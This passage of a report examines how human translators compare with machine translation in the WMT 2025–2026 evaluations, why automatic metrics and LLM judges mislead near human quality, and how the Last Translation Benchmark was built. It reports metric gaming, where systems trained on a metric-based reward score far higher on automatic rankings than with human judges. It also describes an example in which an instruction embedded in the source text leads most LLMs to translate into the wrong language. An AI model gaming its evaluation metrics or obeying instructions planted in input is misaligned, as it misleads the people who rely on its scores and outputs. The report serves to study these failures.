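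The last row of the table compares the human translators indirectly with the best machines. Kanojia and colleagues paired the human entries only with PseudoRef, but they also paired PseudoRef with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT. The figures are averages of their results for the six language pairs that had human entries, weighted by the number of segments or documents. By segment, PseudoRef was 5.3 points behind these machines and 5.7 or 5.8 behind the people, which puts people and machines within about half a point of each other. By document, the same comparison puts the people 2.5 to 4 points ahead.

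This estimate is rough because the human and machine comparisons use different segments. PseudoRef trailed the six systems by between 2.7 points (Chinese to Japanese) and 9.5 points (English to Japanese), so a different mix of languages could move the result by several points in either direction. The row also averages the six systems, and the best of them may have done better than the average. The data are compatible with a tie or a small lead for either side on segments, and they lean towards a human lead on documents, where speech has the most weight.

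### Where the human translators gained their points

Much of the human lead over PseudoRef came from spoken material. Without speech, post-editing's lead falls from 5.8 points to 2.2 by segment and from 12.7 to 1.0 by document, where the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Translation from scratch keeps a clearer lead without speech, at 3.6 points by segment and 5.9 by document.

Kanojia and colleagues found no clear difference between the machine system PseudoRef and human translators on two kinds of text. PseudoRef averaged 0.3 points more than translation from scratch on 295 software segments, and 0.3 points more than post-editing on 437 news segments. The confidence intervals run from about −2.6 to 3.0 and −2.0 to 2.6, so a difference of two points in either direction remains possible. PseudoRef ranked only 13th, so if it is this close to the hired translators on news, the human lead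 that experts found there in 2020 has probably gone, at least for languages and translators like these.

The errors that judges marked help explain the scores. PseudoRef had 1.58 per segment, compared with 1.22 for translation from scratch and 0.81 for post-editing. The figures for major errors were 0.55, 0.30 and 0.36. The from-scratch translators therefore made nearly as many minor errors as the machine (0.92 and 1.03 per segment) but only about half as many major ones. Freitag and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the translations from 2020. Post-editors seem to have removed many minor errors, but their translations had slightly more major errors than those made from scratch.

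Very poor translations were also more common in the machine's output. Judges scored 15.0% of PseudoRef's segments below 50, compared with 10.8% for post-editing. Two translations with similar averages can differ in this rate, which matters to anyone who plans to publish without checking. The rate may be lower for machines in general, because PseudoRef sometimes selected output from weaker models. It was within 2.1 points of each of the six leading systems on segments where it had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but at least 14 points behind all of them where it had kept one from a smaller open model.

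Only six of the 16 language pairs had a human entry, so first place across those six does not establish first place across the whole task. The six were Czech to German, Chinese to Japanese, and English to German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. The other ten include English to Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh, where machines have less text to learn from and a human lead might be larger. They also include English to Russian and to both written forms of Chinese, where a machine win might be more likely. The six pairs with a human entry do not seem to have been unusually easy, since PseudoRef averaged about 76.2 in them and 75.8 overall.

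### The quality of the hired translators

Some of the translators who produce WMT's human entry do poor work. In the 2024 evaluation by Kocmi and colleagues, for example, the human reference for English to Hindi was poor. Beating it is a much smaller achievement than beating a skilled Hindi translator, but both count as the same human loss in the tally of winning clusters. Because there are only 11 language pairs, changing the result for one moves the human share by nine percentage points.

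This problem is hard to detect from the scores alone. When a machine outscores the only human translation, the machine may be excellent or the translator may have been careless. A second independent human translation helps, as it did in the re-examinations of Microsoft's claim. If two translators working separately both score below the same system, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation. But every extra translation costs money, and WMT has instead been leaving many language pairs without any human reference.

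For 2026 the organisers rewrote the brief for translators and encouraged them to post-edit machine output. This should raise the minimum standard, because a translator in a hurry now starts from a competent draft. But a win for post-editing doesn't show that people working alone would also win, so a single "human" column combining both kinds of entry would be misleading.

Developers have begun to treat human references as fallible too. When Kocmi and colleagues were selecting training documents for Cohere's model, they compared any human translation they had with an early model's output, and classed the document as easy if the machine's version was better. They used human-made translation pairs only in the first stage of training, then switched to translations that models had written, corrected and selected, with an LLM judging quality. Its judgments can be wrong, particularly in smaller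 languages, where the team found that one round of training had made some translations worse.

By 2026, a machine translation "system" could also be a long process of drafting and checking. One of the six systems compared above is UvA-MT, from the University of Amsterdam. To produce its translations, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a document eight times, with every version after the first meant to improve on the one before. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the drafts in pairs, in both orders because LLM judges often favour a translation for its position. It compared each model's drafts with one another, then compared the best draft from each model with the other model's drafts, making 142 comparisons per document.

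A fair human counterpart would be a team with several translators and an editor, which WMT does not usually pay for. A single professional translation is still a reasonable benchmark for a customer choosing between a cheap automatic service and an ordinary agency, but it is much too low for judging whether machines have reached the limit of human skill.

### Why the yearly results do not form a trend

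The fall from 7 of 11 language pairs to 6 of 15 would be too small to show a change even if the two tests had been identical. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 43% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.43). The real uncertainty is probably greater, because Fisher's test treats the language pairs as independent, while many of them share the same systems and often the same source texts.

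The tests also covered different language pairs. Eleven of the 23 pairs planned for 2026 were new, including English to Thai, Kazakh and Northern Sámi. Even if the systems stay the same, adding a language that machines translate badly tends to raise the human share, provided that someone supplies a human translation, and adding one they translate well tends to lower it. Tracking progress would require comparing the same pairs each year, which leaves even fewer results.

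Some changes probably favoured people. Difficulty sampling selected text on which machines were likely to fail. Judging translations against the video penalises a system that faithfully translates an error in the transcript, although some 2026 entrants worked around this. Cohere's team made its own transcripts of the English videos, and the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a paper by the company Dubformer subtitled "Translating the Video, Not the Transcript". WMT also planned to collect fewer proprietary models for most language pairs in 2026, which could remove some of the strongest competitors.

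Other changes may have favoured machines. Instructions to preserve HTML tags or apply a glossary reward consistency that software can check automatically and a tired translator may neglect. Each additional strong system also adds another chance for a machine to beat the human reference. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked the systems by automatic metrics, and the organisers later replaced that ranking with the results of the human evaluation. For 2026 they planned to have people judge every submission except obviously broken ones.

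More precise scoring can also reduce the human share, even if the translations stay the same, because it breaks up ties at the top. A human reference that is slightly worse than the leader then falls into a lower cluster. The move from the single scores of 2023 to ESA, and then to contrastive ESA, may have had this effect.

The 2026 result cannot be compared directly with the 2024 and 2025 figures. Kanojia and colleagues averaged each entry's scores across all its language pairs, whereas the earlier figures count the pairs in which the human translation reached the winning cluster. An entry that won by wide margins in Icelandic and Estonian could have the highest average even if it lost narrowly in German and Japanese.

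## Why automatic scores mislead near the human level

Most published scores for translation systems come from automatic metrics, which distinguish good systems from bad ones fairly reliably. But when all the translations being compared are about as good as a professional's, the differences between them are often smaller than the metric's errors. Training a system to score well on a metric makes its scores even less reliable, because the system learns to exploit those errors.

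### How a trained metric learns

COMET-22 is a widely used trained metric. As Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe it, its developers took an existing multilingual language model and trained it further on human ratings, from WMT's 2017 to 2019 evaluations and one other collection. In outline, each rating goes through these steps:

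1. The language model turns the source, the translation and the human reference into three lists of numbers.
2. A smaller network combines the lists into a predicted score, m.
3. The training program compares m with the score a person gave, h, and calculates the squared error, (m − h)².
4. It adjusts the weights of the networks slightly to make the error smaller.

A metric trained to minimize squared error will tend to predict the average rating that people gave to similar translations. This works well for the kinds of translation in its training data. But few systems in 2017 to 2019 translated as well as today's, and annotators often disagreed about the best output, so the ratings give the metric little basis for separating two excellent translations. Any difference it predicts may come from features that correlated with quality among weaker systems, or that the earlier annotators happened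 to like, such as literal wording. Alon Lavie said on a Slator podcast about the WMT25 results that metrics built on older data, particularly COMET, had underperformed because of biases they had absorbed.

Good translations would be hard to rank even if the metric were equally precise at every level of quality. Suppose its score for each translation is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. If one translation is really 20 points better than another, the metric puts them in the right order 92% of the time. If the real difference is 3 points, the order is right only 58% of the time.

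Real metrics do about this badly on recent systems. Kanojia and colleagues compared MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET with human scores for 25,824 translations from WMT25. The metrics agreed with people about which of two translations was better 56% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human scores.

Even with scores averaged over a whole test, MetricX put only about 65% of system pairs in the same order as the human judges, and xCOMET about 56%. Some of the disagreement arose because the paired systems were close in quality. But averaging should cancel random errors, so the figures also suggest systematic errors, where a metric consistently overrates certain kinds of system.

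### Choosing translations by their scores

Many systems write several translations and keep the one with the highest metric score. That score is m = q + e, where q is the translation's true quality and e is the metric's error. Picking the highest m favours translations with a high e as well as those with a high q.

Suppose a system writes five candidate translations and submits the one a metric scores highest. If the standard deviation is 3 points for the candidates' true quality and 4 for the metric's errors, it is 5 for the scores, since 3² + 4² = 5². On average, the highest of the five scores is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 5.8 points. True quality accounts for only 9/25 of the variance in scores, so the real gain is 2.1 points. The other 3.7 points come from metric error, and a rival that submits its first attempt doesn't get them.

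Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times and builds the result into the model. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes a group of translations and a reward program scores each one. Training then makes each translation more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of the division, rewards of 0.900, 0.902 and 0.904 produce the same advantages as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the translations are nearly equal in quality, the model may be learning mostly from the reward program's errors. *GRRM* (2026) describes a reward model that scores the whole group together, because metrics that score each translation in isolation miss fine differences.

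Metrics can also favor translations that are grossly wrong. When Kanojia and colleagues used metrics to choose translations for WMT26, 145 of the 3,277 documents they first selected were in the wrong language. Of 198 texts that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. A penalty based on a language identification program solved the problem.

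### The two rankings of Shy-hunyuan-MT

Tencent's 7-billion-parameter model, Shy-hunyuan-MT, is the clearest case of a system doing much better on automatic metrics than in human evaluation. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its training reward as 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × a score from the LLM DeepSeek-V3. The team used the same reward to train a second model, which takes five candidate translations and either picks the highest-scoring one or writes a new version based on all five.

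For most language pairs, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* based its automatic ranking on XCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two LLM judges. Tencent had trained its system, Shy, on a metric closely related to one of these five scores and on an LLM judge much like the two used in the ranking. Shy came first in every pair except English to Bhojpuri, where the organisers used only a version of chrF. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported that Tencent's models had taken the top spot in 30 of 31 pairs.

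The human evaluation covers 16 language pairs, including English to Italian, which had no human translation. The automatic ranking put Shy ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15 of them, but human judges gave Gemini the higher average score in 14.

| From English to | Shy's automatic rank | Shy's rank with human judges | Shy's human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
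| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy was still a good system for its size. It reached the winning cluster in three of the 16 language pairs, and in ten it was the best of the "constrained" entries, which had to be open, fairly small and trained on public data. But the metrics wrongly ranked it above much stronger models. The metric rankings differed most from the judges' rankings in Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and judges gave those translations scores near zero.

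Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training reward may explain the difference between the rankings. The separate scores for English to Czech fit that explanation. Gemini scored higher than Shy with both LLM judges, though by only 0.1 points with one of them, and human judges later also rated Gemini higher. Shy scored higher on all three trained metrics, including XCOMET, where it received 0.639 to Gemini's 0.574. Proving that the reward was responsible would require training the same model with a different reward.

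The bias was already known. *Favi-Score* (2024) describes a WMT comparison in which COMET-22 placed much higher than people had a system that reranks its outputs, and placed a human reference much lower than they had. WMT's organisers also warned in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) that systems using COMET or MetricX in training would receive artificially high scores.

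### MetricX and human scores for seven models

PseudoRef takes its translations from two large commercial models, Gemini and GPT-5.5, and five smaller open ones. Kanojia and colleagues relied mainly on MetricX to choose among the models' outputs, and human judges then scored the chosen translations.

| Model | Human score (higher is better) | MetricX error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 5.11 |
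| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 5.06 |
| Aya Expanse | 67.1 | 12.53 |
| Tower-Plus | 63.9 | 9.51 |
| EuroLLM | 62.6 | 13.03 |
| TranslateGemma | 54.1 | 4.63 |
| HY-MT | 52.8 | 5.40 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. MetricX gave TranslateGemma the best score of the seven, while people scored it almost 27 points below Gemini.

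The correlation is weak evidence by itself because, with only seven models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. The two columns also cover different translations, since MetricX scored everything each model produced, but people scored only what the selection procedure had kept. The human scores for a model like EuroLLM therefore reflect its best work.

Another comparison in the study avoids this problem by grouping documents according to which kind of model MetricX rated best. Where that was one of the two commercial models, human judges gave PseudoRef an average of 83.1 and Gemini 84.3. In the 1,579 of 2,292 documents where it was a smaller open model, PseudoRef averaged 69.8 and Gemini 80.8. Relying on MetricX therefore lowered the human scores by 11 points on most of the test, compared with using Gemini.

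Simpler scores can still rank a field that includes many weak systems. When Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 WMT26 systems by chrF against a human reference, about 91% of system pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. Their machine-made references worked equally well overall. However, GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of those references, got the highest chrF of any system, while human judges placed it eighth.

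### FACET and human translation from scratch

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes an evaluator that uses GPT-4.1 mini, an LLM, without a reference translation. One pass checks the meaning against the source, a second proofreads the translation alone, and a third looks for inconsistent names and terms across the whole translated document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and a segment's score is the negative of the sum of its error severities.

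FACET ranked human post-editing first or second in all six language pairs where it appeared, but ranked translation from scratch, the human judges' overall winner, about 13th on average. FACET's and the judges' rankings cover different languages, but this does not fully explain the gap. In the three pairs where both evaluations included a from-scratch translation, FACET ranked it 15th (Czech to German), 9th (English to Estonian) and 8th (English to Icelandic).

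FACET's developers considered two explanations: it may reward polish, which post-edited text has more of, or penalise the freer wording of someone who translates from scratch. The errors that human judges marked suggest that polish is not the whole explanation. If a minor error counts 1.5 and a major one 3.5, the midpoints of FACET's scale, those errors add up to 1.9 per segment for post-editing, 2.4 for translation from scratch and 3.5 for PseudoRef. These totals put post-editing ahead of translation from scratch, but they don't put a dozen machines ahead of it too. FACET probably also marked wording that the judges accepted, or missed errors that they noticed in machine output. The calculation is rough because judges did not score all three entries on the same texts.

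For speech, FACET worked from transcripts while the human judges watched the videos, so it could mark a translator down on accuracy for correcting a mistake in the transcript. The judges scored the two human entries 14 and 20 points above PseudoRef, and a text-only evaluator cannot detect much of that lead.

FACET also gave GPT-5.5 a better average rank (4.6) than Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.5). But with human judges, Gemini's lead over PseudoRef was two to three points larger than GPT-5.5's. LLM judges tend to favour their own output over equally good work by other models. That bias may extend to related models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.5, which both come from OpenAI.

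### What LLM judges do well and badly

LLM judges can do better than FACET's small model. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues found that strong LLMs were the best automatic method for ranking whole systems, although chrF and two other reference-based metrics beat them on single segments.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, compared LLM judges with professional linguists on 600 English-to-Russian translations. Their strongest judge, which combines the marks of three LLMs, found 60% of the errors that an expert had marked, while another expert found 47%. It also did better on F1, which takes false alarms into account (52.1 compared with 45.5), and cost about a twentieth as much. When choosing between two translations of the same text, the human expert agreed with other experts 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the LLMs, but with only 300 such pairs, chance could explain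 the difference.

In October 2026, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao at Apple published a broader test of four LLMs, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They measured agreement among human annotators using Krippendorff's α, then replaced one annotator with an LLM and calculated α again. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule requires at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

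The test on WMT25 data covered 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and people was significantly higher than agreement among people in 8 of them, four of which were literary. It was significantly lower in 20, and the other 16 showed no clear difference. The other three LLMs did worse. The test did not include speech.

The LLMs had particular trouble with minor errors, which matter more as systems improve and serious errors become rare. They also misjudged the Egyptian Arabic translations, about 60% of which were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Human annotators consistently scored these at zero, and their agreement (α) was above 0.90. The LLMs gave them high scores, despite instructions in the prompt to give zero.

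Almaghout and colleagues warn that an LLM that beats human–human agreement can't necessarily replace human judges, because the human agreement is so weak. It was below 0.667 in nearly all the combinations, and one careless annotator can lower it enough for an LLM to beat it. On a separate test of English to Hindi and English to Thai, two rounds of human annotation agreed no better than chance, while Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other. The researchers suspect that one human round was faulty and suggest using LLMs to find such problems.

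### Whether evaluation has reached human parity

Researchers usually grade a metric by how closely it matches human judgments. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) graded human annotators the same way, and the best metrics often ranked level with the annotators or higher. Proietti and colleagues therefore ask whether researchers can still reliably measure improvements in evaluation.

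Matching one annotator is a fairly low standard for a metric. If an annotator's random error is as large as the real variation in quality, that person's ratings have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. A metric with a correlation of 0.75 would beat every such annotator individually, but the average of three independent annotators would reach 0.87. Adding annotators helps to the extent that their errors are independent, while running the same metric again mostly repeats its errors.

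The standard also depends on the annotators. In the English-to-Russian study, Popov and colleagues found that WMT's annotators marked only 12% of the errors that an expert marked. A metric could match those annotators and still be far worse than an expert. WMT's human scores probably don't reflect some of the differences between two good translations.

Automatic evaluation may regain some precision when the program compares two candidate translations directly. In the doctoral thesis *Towards better measurement of progress in machine translation*, Proietti (2026) reports that this makes evaluation of high-quality translations more accurate.

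### Progress curves based on automatic scores

A chart of automatic scores over time can overstate or understate progress. Scores rise faster than quality if developers train systems on the metric, and they may level off while quality is still improving if the metric can't distinguish between very good translations.

The English-to-Czech results show how large the distortion can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.051 higher than Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, on XCOMET, and 13 points higher with human judges. Shy scored another 0.065 above Gemini on XCOMET. A progress chart based on XCOMET would show Shy as a bigger advance than the step from Gemma to Gemini, but human judges scored it 1.6 points below Gemini.

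The human level on such a chart is also unreliable. In 2026, FACET's ranking put a dozen machines above human translators working from scratch, but human judges still ranked those translators first. The date when a curve of automatic scores crosses the human line is therefore poor evidence of when machines caught up. Such a curve is more useful if the systems weren't trained on the metric behind it, and if human judges regularly score old and new systems together to check that a given rise in the metric still means the same improvement in quality.

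## The Last Translation Benchmark of 2026

A translation that scores 86 instead of 90 may contain a serious mistake or no mistake, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. The Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces such scores with yes-or-no checks for known problems. Contributors collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most leading systems translated badly, and wrote down what a correct translation of each would have to get right. In the main comparison, the best machine passes about 42% of the examples and the human translations pass about 99%. Both figures depend on how the contributors chose the examples, so neither estimates how well people or machines translate ordinary text.

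### How contributors built it

Between May and September 2026, contributors submitted examples through a website, which took them through these steps:

1. The contributor chooses two languages, enters a text, image, recording or video, and supplies a correct translation.
2. The site displays translations by up to ten systems, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate.
3. The contributor looks for mistakes that the systems share and writes one or more verification rules, each a pass-or-fail test for a single problem.
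4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the checker, compares every translation with every rule. The example qualifies only if the contributor's own translation passes and no more than two of the machine translations do.
5. Another contributor who knows both languages approves the example or sends it back. This reviewer considers whether an expert translator could pass with the same input, and whether the machines' error would matter to a reader.

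Contributors needed about ten attempts to find each valid example. The guidelines prohibit texts that are merely ambiguous, such as "We looked for a match" with no context, but allow the same sentence if the text first mentions starting a fire.

About 95% of the examples are plain text, averaging 20 words, and 73% are for translation into English. Nearly 60% of the non-English entries are in languages with plenty of digital text, so small languages are not the main source of difficulty. To compare systems, Zouhar and colleagues selected 911 text examples, favouring the hardest ones and those that systems translated in different ways. A translation passes only if it satisfies all of the example's rules.

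### The two nurses

In one example, the sentence to translate into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", also means "sister" and is feminine. English "nurse" has no gender, so the translator has to infer from the men's record that these nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all wrote "sestry", the plural of "sestra". The contributor wrote "dva noví zdravotníci", in which all three words are masculine.

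The rule for this example prohibits "sestra" and similar words that imply women. An LLM that missed the clue while translating might miss it again when asked for a general quality score, but the rule specifies what to look for.

The rule checks only the gender. The human translation passes even though "zdravotníci", a general word for health workers, no longer specifies that the men are nurses. A translation with the right gender and the wrong distance would also pass. A translation can therefore pass an example by avoiding its particular trap, even if it doesn't translate the whole sentence well.

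### Pass rates

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 systems and repeated the checks with six different LLMs. The table gives the results for some of them.

| Translator | Displayed to contributors | Pass rate with Qwen 3.7 Plus as checker | Range across six checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 99.8% | 90.0–99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 41.9% | 37.3–43.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 31.9% | 28.2–36.2% |
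| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 19.4% | 15.4–23.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 13.0% | 10.9–16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 6.1% | 4.5–9.5% |
| Google Translate | Yes | 1.6% | 1.1–3.7% |

The human score is high by construction, because the same person wrote the translation and the rules, and the site rejected any example whose human translation failed. The lowest human scores, 90.0% and 91.3%, come from two smaller checkers, which apparently reject about one correct translation in ten.

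A real human baseline would need other translators to work from the source alone, without seeing the rules. Some would surely fail. One French example depends on knowing that "mon pain", literally "my bread", can mean "my crush", which many competent translators may never have heard. The reviewers judged that an expert could pass each example, but they had already seen the answers, which tends to make a problem look easier.

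The entry rule also limits the machine scores. If no more than two of the ten displayed systems are allowed to pass an example, their average pass rate at submission cannot exceed 20%, however good they are. On the 911 examples, the ten systems average about 11% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker.

The differences between systems are more informative. The entry rule allowed one or two systems to pass every example, so it did not force Gemini's score down to 42%. The examples were also hard for the 19 systems that contributors never saw. The best of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 19.4%, though it still outscored eight of the ten displayed systems. The comparison does not include newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so 42% may no longer be the best a machine can do.

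### Human ratings with and without the rules

Because the contributors wrote both the rules and the human translations, Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 other people to rate a sample of 317 examples in 19 language pairs. The raters were fluent in both languages and used contrastive ESA to score each translation, first without the rules and then with them. They were free to disagree with a rule.

| Translator | Score without rules | Score with rules |
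|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human lead over Gemini was 4.4 points without the rules and 22.7 with them. Gemini's score fell by 8.9 points, probably because the rules drew attention to errors that raters had overlooked or considered minor. A hurried reader may not notice an error in a fluent sentence, such as one about two female nurses.

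Slightly more than half of the change came from the human translations, which gained 9.4 points. The rules may have helped raters see why a translation used unusual wording. For example, a contributor translated a Thai pun about a chubby elephant as "elephant? elefat!" Without an explanation, a rater could mistake "elefat" for a typo.

Showing raters the rules also gave the human translations an unfair advantage, because the contributor had prepared for exactly the problems the rules covered. Another expert might have cared more about other problems, and Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have disagreed with contributors about which ones were important. The 4.4-point lead is probably too small because raters missed real errors, and the 22.7-point lead is probably too large because the rules favored the human translations.

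Even so, raters who had not seen the rules scored Gemini fairly close to the human translators, although contributors had chosen the texts because machines failed on them. Gemini's average of 77 is in the range that the rating guidelines describe as needing light proofreading. A single wrong word can fail an example while only partly lowering the translation's quality score, so a system can have a low pass rate even if most of its translations are usable.

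### Noticing a problem and solving it

In another experiment, Zouhar and colleagues tested whether LLMs fail because they don't notice the difficulty or because they can't deal with it. Without rules in the prompt, the models passed an average of 7.3% of the examples. Adding the human-written rules to the translation prompt raised the average to 89.8%. When the models translated with rules they had written themselves, it rose only to 13.0%.

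The prompt told the models how many rules to write and gave three examples of good ones, so they had a cue to look for traps. They still gained only 5.7 points, compared with 82.5 from the human rules, and the researchers attribute even that gain to longer reasoning.

LLMs had the same trouble when judging translations. When asked for a general quality score, all six LLMs tested scored Gemini's translations above the human ones. When given the rules, the same six passed the human translations more than twice as often as Gemini's.

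These results support the idea that current models can often solve a problem they fail to notice, but less often than the jump to 89.8% suggests, because many rules contain the answer. In the nurse example, a model presumably already knows that men can be nurses and that Czech has masculine words for the job, so the rule mainly makes it connect the two facts. But the rule for "mon pain" supplies the meaning of the slang, which the model may never have learned, so passing with that rule shows only that the model can use a definition it has been given.

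A fairer test of noticing would identify the problem without solving it, for example by telling the model to check the nurses' gender. Some existing rules already do this. An instruction to produce a creative pun, for instance, leaves the model to find the pun. Zouhar and colleagues warn that such rules may not be enough.

The averages are also a poor guide to the best models. The starting average was 7.3%, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 42%, so most of the models included must have been much weaker. A stronger model might gain more from checking its own work.

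LLMs can write useful checks when they have better information, such as corrected translations. For *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of translating the text in images, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the scoring criteria from translations that people had already corrected, and people then revised the criteria. A model translating a new text has no corrected translation to work from. A customer could supply guidance instead, but identifying the places where a translation is likely to go wrong is already a good part of the translator's job.

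### The kinds of difficulty

Two linguists studied a sample of the examples and labelled what made each one hard. An LLM then labelled the full set, often giving an example more than one label.

| Source of difficulty | Labels | Common types | A failed translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right sense | 1,859 | Words with several meanings (946), collocations (319) | An academic "paper" becomes German "Papier", the material |
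| Meaning that the separate words don't give | 1,430 | Metaphor (1,082), wordplay (196) | A Catalan idiom about an unopened melon, meaning an unknown quantity, becomes "a bad egg" |
| Differences between languages or varieties | 1,584 | Features of one variety (699), words that need a whole phrase (315), false friends (295) | An Italian question about the English for "formaggio" becomes "How do you say cheese in English?" |
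| Unusual or misleading wording | 318 | Sentences that invite a wrong first reading (128), deliberate confusion (118) | "Thr r nl 4 lft", which should become German without vowels, stays in English |
| Knowledge of the world | 2,328 | Cultural references (986), social and other conventions (480), slang (453) | A Korean shopkeeper's polite word for an elderly customer becomes "Grandma" |
| Constraints on input or output | 323 | Images, sound or video (189), output language (95) | An error message limited to fewer than 20 characters comes back with 38 |

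Metaphors, words with several meanings and cultural references each appear in a quarter to a third of the examples. All three have been difficult for translation software for decades. Other failures are peculiar to LLMs. One English text for translation into French begins with a bracketed instruction that the target language should be Japanese. Most LLMs followed the instruction and wrote Japanese, an error unrelated to their French, while Google Translate translated the instruction into French along with the rest.

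Many of the difficulties are in understanding the source. Zouhar and colleagues took 100 examples and had an LLM adapt each one to five new target languages. About 31% of the adaptations passed the automatic checks and a human review. Source-language idioms transferred well. The Hindi idiom "a difference of nineteen and twenty" means hardly any difference, and models that translated it literally into English made the same mistake in Czech. Examples that depend on the grammar of the original target language often didn't transfer, since a rule about gender agreement doesn't apply to Chinese.

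The label counts do not measure how often these problems occur in ordinary work, because contributors were looking for failures and some enjoyed inventing puzzles, such as the sentence without vowels. The mix of languages also reflects who took part. Telugu has 299 examples, more than Chinese or Spanish.

### Selection against current systems

A collection of machine failures cannot measure the average gap between people and machines, even if every example is fair. Suppose a machine makes a serious error in 2% of ordinary texts and a human translator in 3%, independently of each other. In 100,000 texts, only the machine would fail on 1,940 and only the human on 2,940. A benchmark that requires a machine failure and a correct human translation could include only the 1,940. The human would score 100% on it and the machine zero, although the machine is more reliable overall.

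Test builders can also select hard texts without requiring any system to fail on them. For *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts from 12 fields, including law, medicine and history. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each candidate pair from 0 to 100 for specialist knowledge (D) and translation difficulty (F), and a third score (T) measured how many technical terms the pair contained. They calculated hardness as 0.4D + 0.4F + 0.2T and kept the hardest pairs in each field.

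An LLM judge gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 90 and 93 points out of 100 on this material, only two to five points less than on FLORES-200, a general test of short sentences. Weaker systems lost more; Microsoft Translator, for instance, fell from 89 to 78 when translating into English. The test separates weak systems from strong ones but hardly distinguishes among the strong ones.

Newer models have not changed this. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent, which also built HardMTBench, lists scores between 91 and 92 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, using the same judge model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had already averaged 92.0 and 91.5 across the two directions. Either the best systems have little left to improve on these texts, or the judge can't detect the improvement.

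The difference between a pass rate of 42% and a score above 90 thus comes from both the choice of texts and how they are scored. The Last Translation Benchmark uses texts that machines had already failed on, and fails a translation for one specific error. HardMTBench uses texts that a model predicted would be hard, and averages general quality scores.

The Last Translation Benchmark is better suited to tracking the same failures over time. Its examples and rules stay fixed within a version, so researchers can test a 2027 model against the 2026 checks without having people rate the older systems again. If pass rates on the 911 examples rose to 90%, most of these human advantages would have proved temporary. If models improved on slang and word senses but still often failed at wordplay, the human advantage in wordplay would be more likely to last.

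Part of any early rise in scores could be luck. LLMs often translate the same text differently on different runs. If a model gets a sentence right half the time, contributors will keep the sentence only if they happen to see the model fail, and the unchanged model will translate it correctly on about half of later runs. Retesting the old models alongside the new ones would show how much of the rise comes from this effect. Models could also memorise the benchmark, because its examples, rules and correct translations are public. Zouhar and colleagues ask developers not to train on them except in controlled research.

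The researchers plan to release further versions with new examples, chosen by testing them against the systems current at the time. Machine scores on each new version will start low because of the entry rule, so machines could score 40% on a future version and still have improved since 2026. The effort needed to find new failures would be a better sign of progress. If contributors come to need a hundred attempts per example instead of ten, serious machine errors will probably have become much rarer, at least the kinds contributors know how to look for.

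## Literary translation

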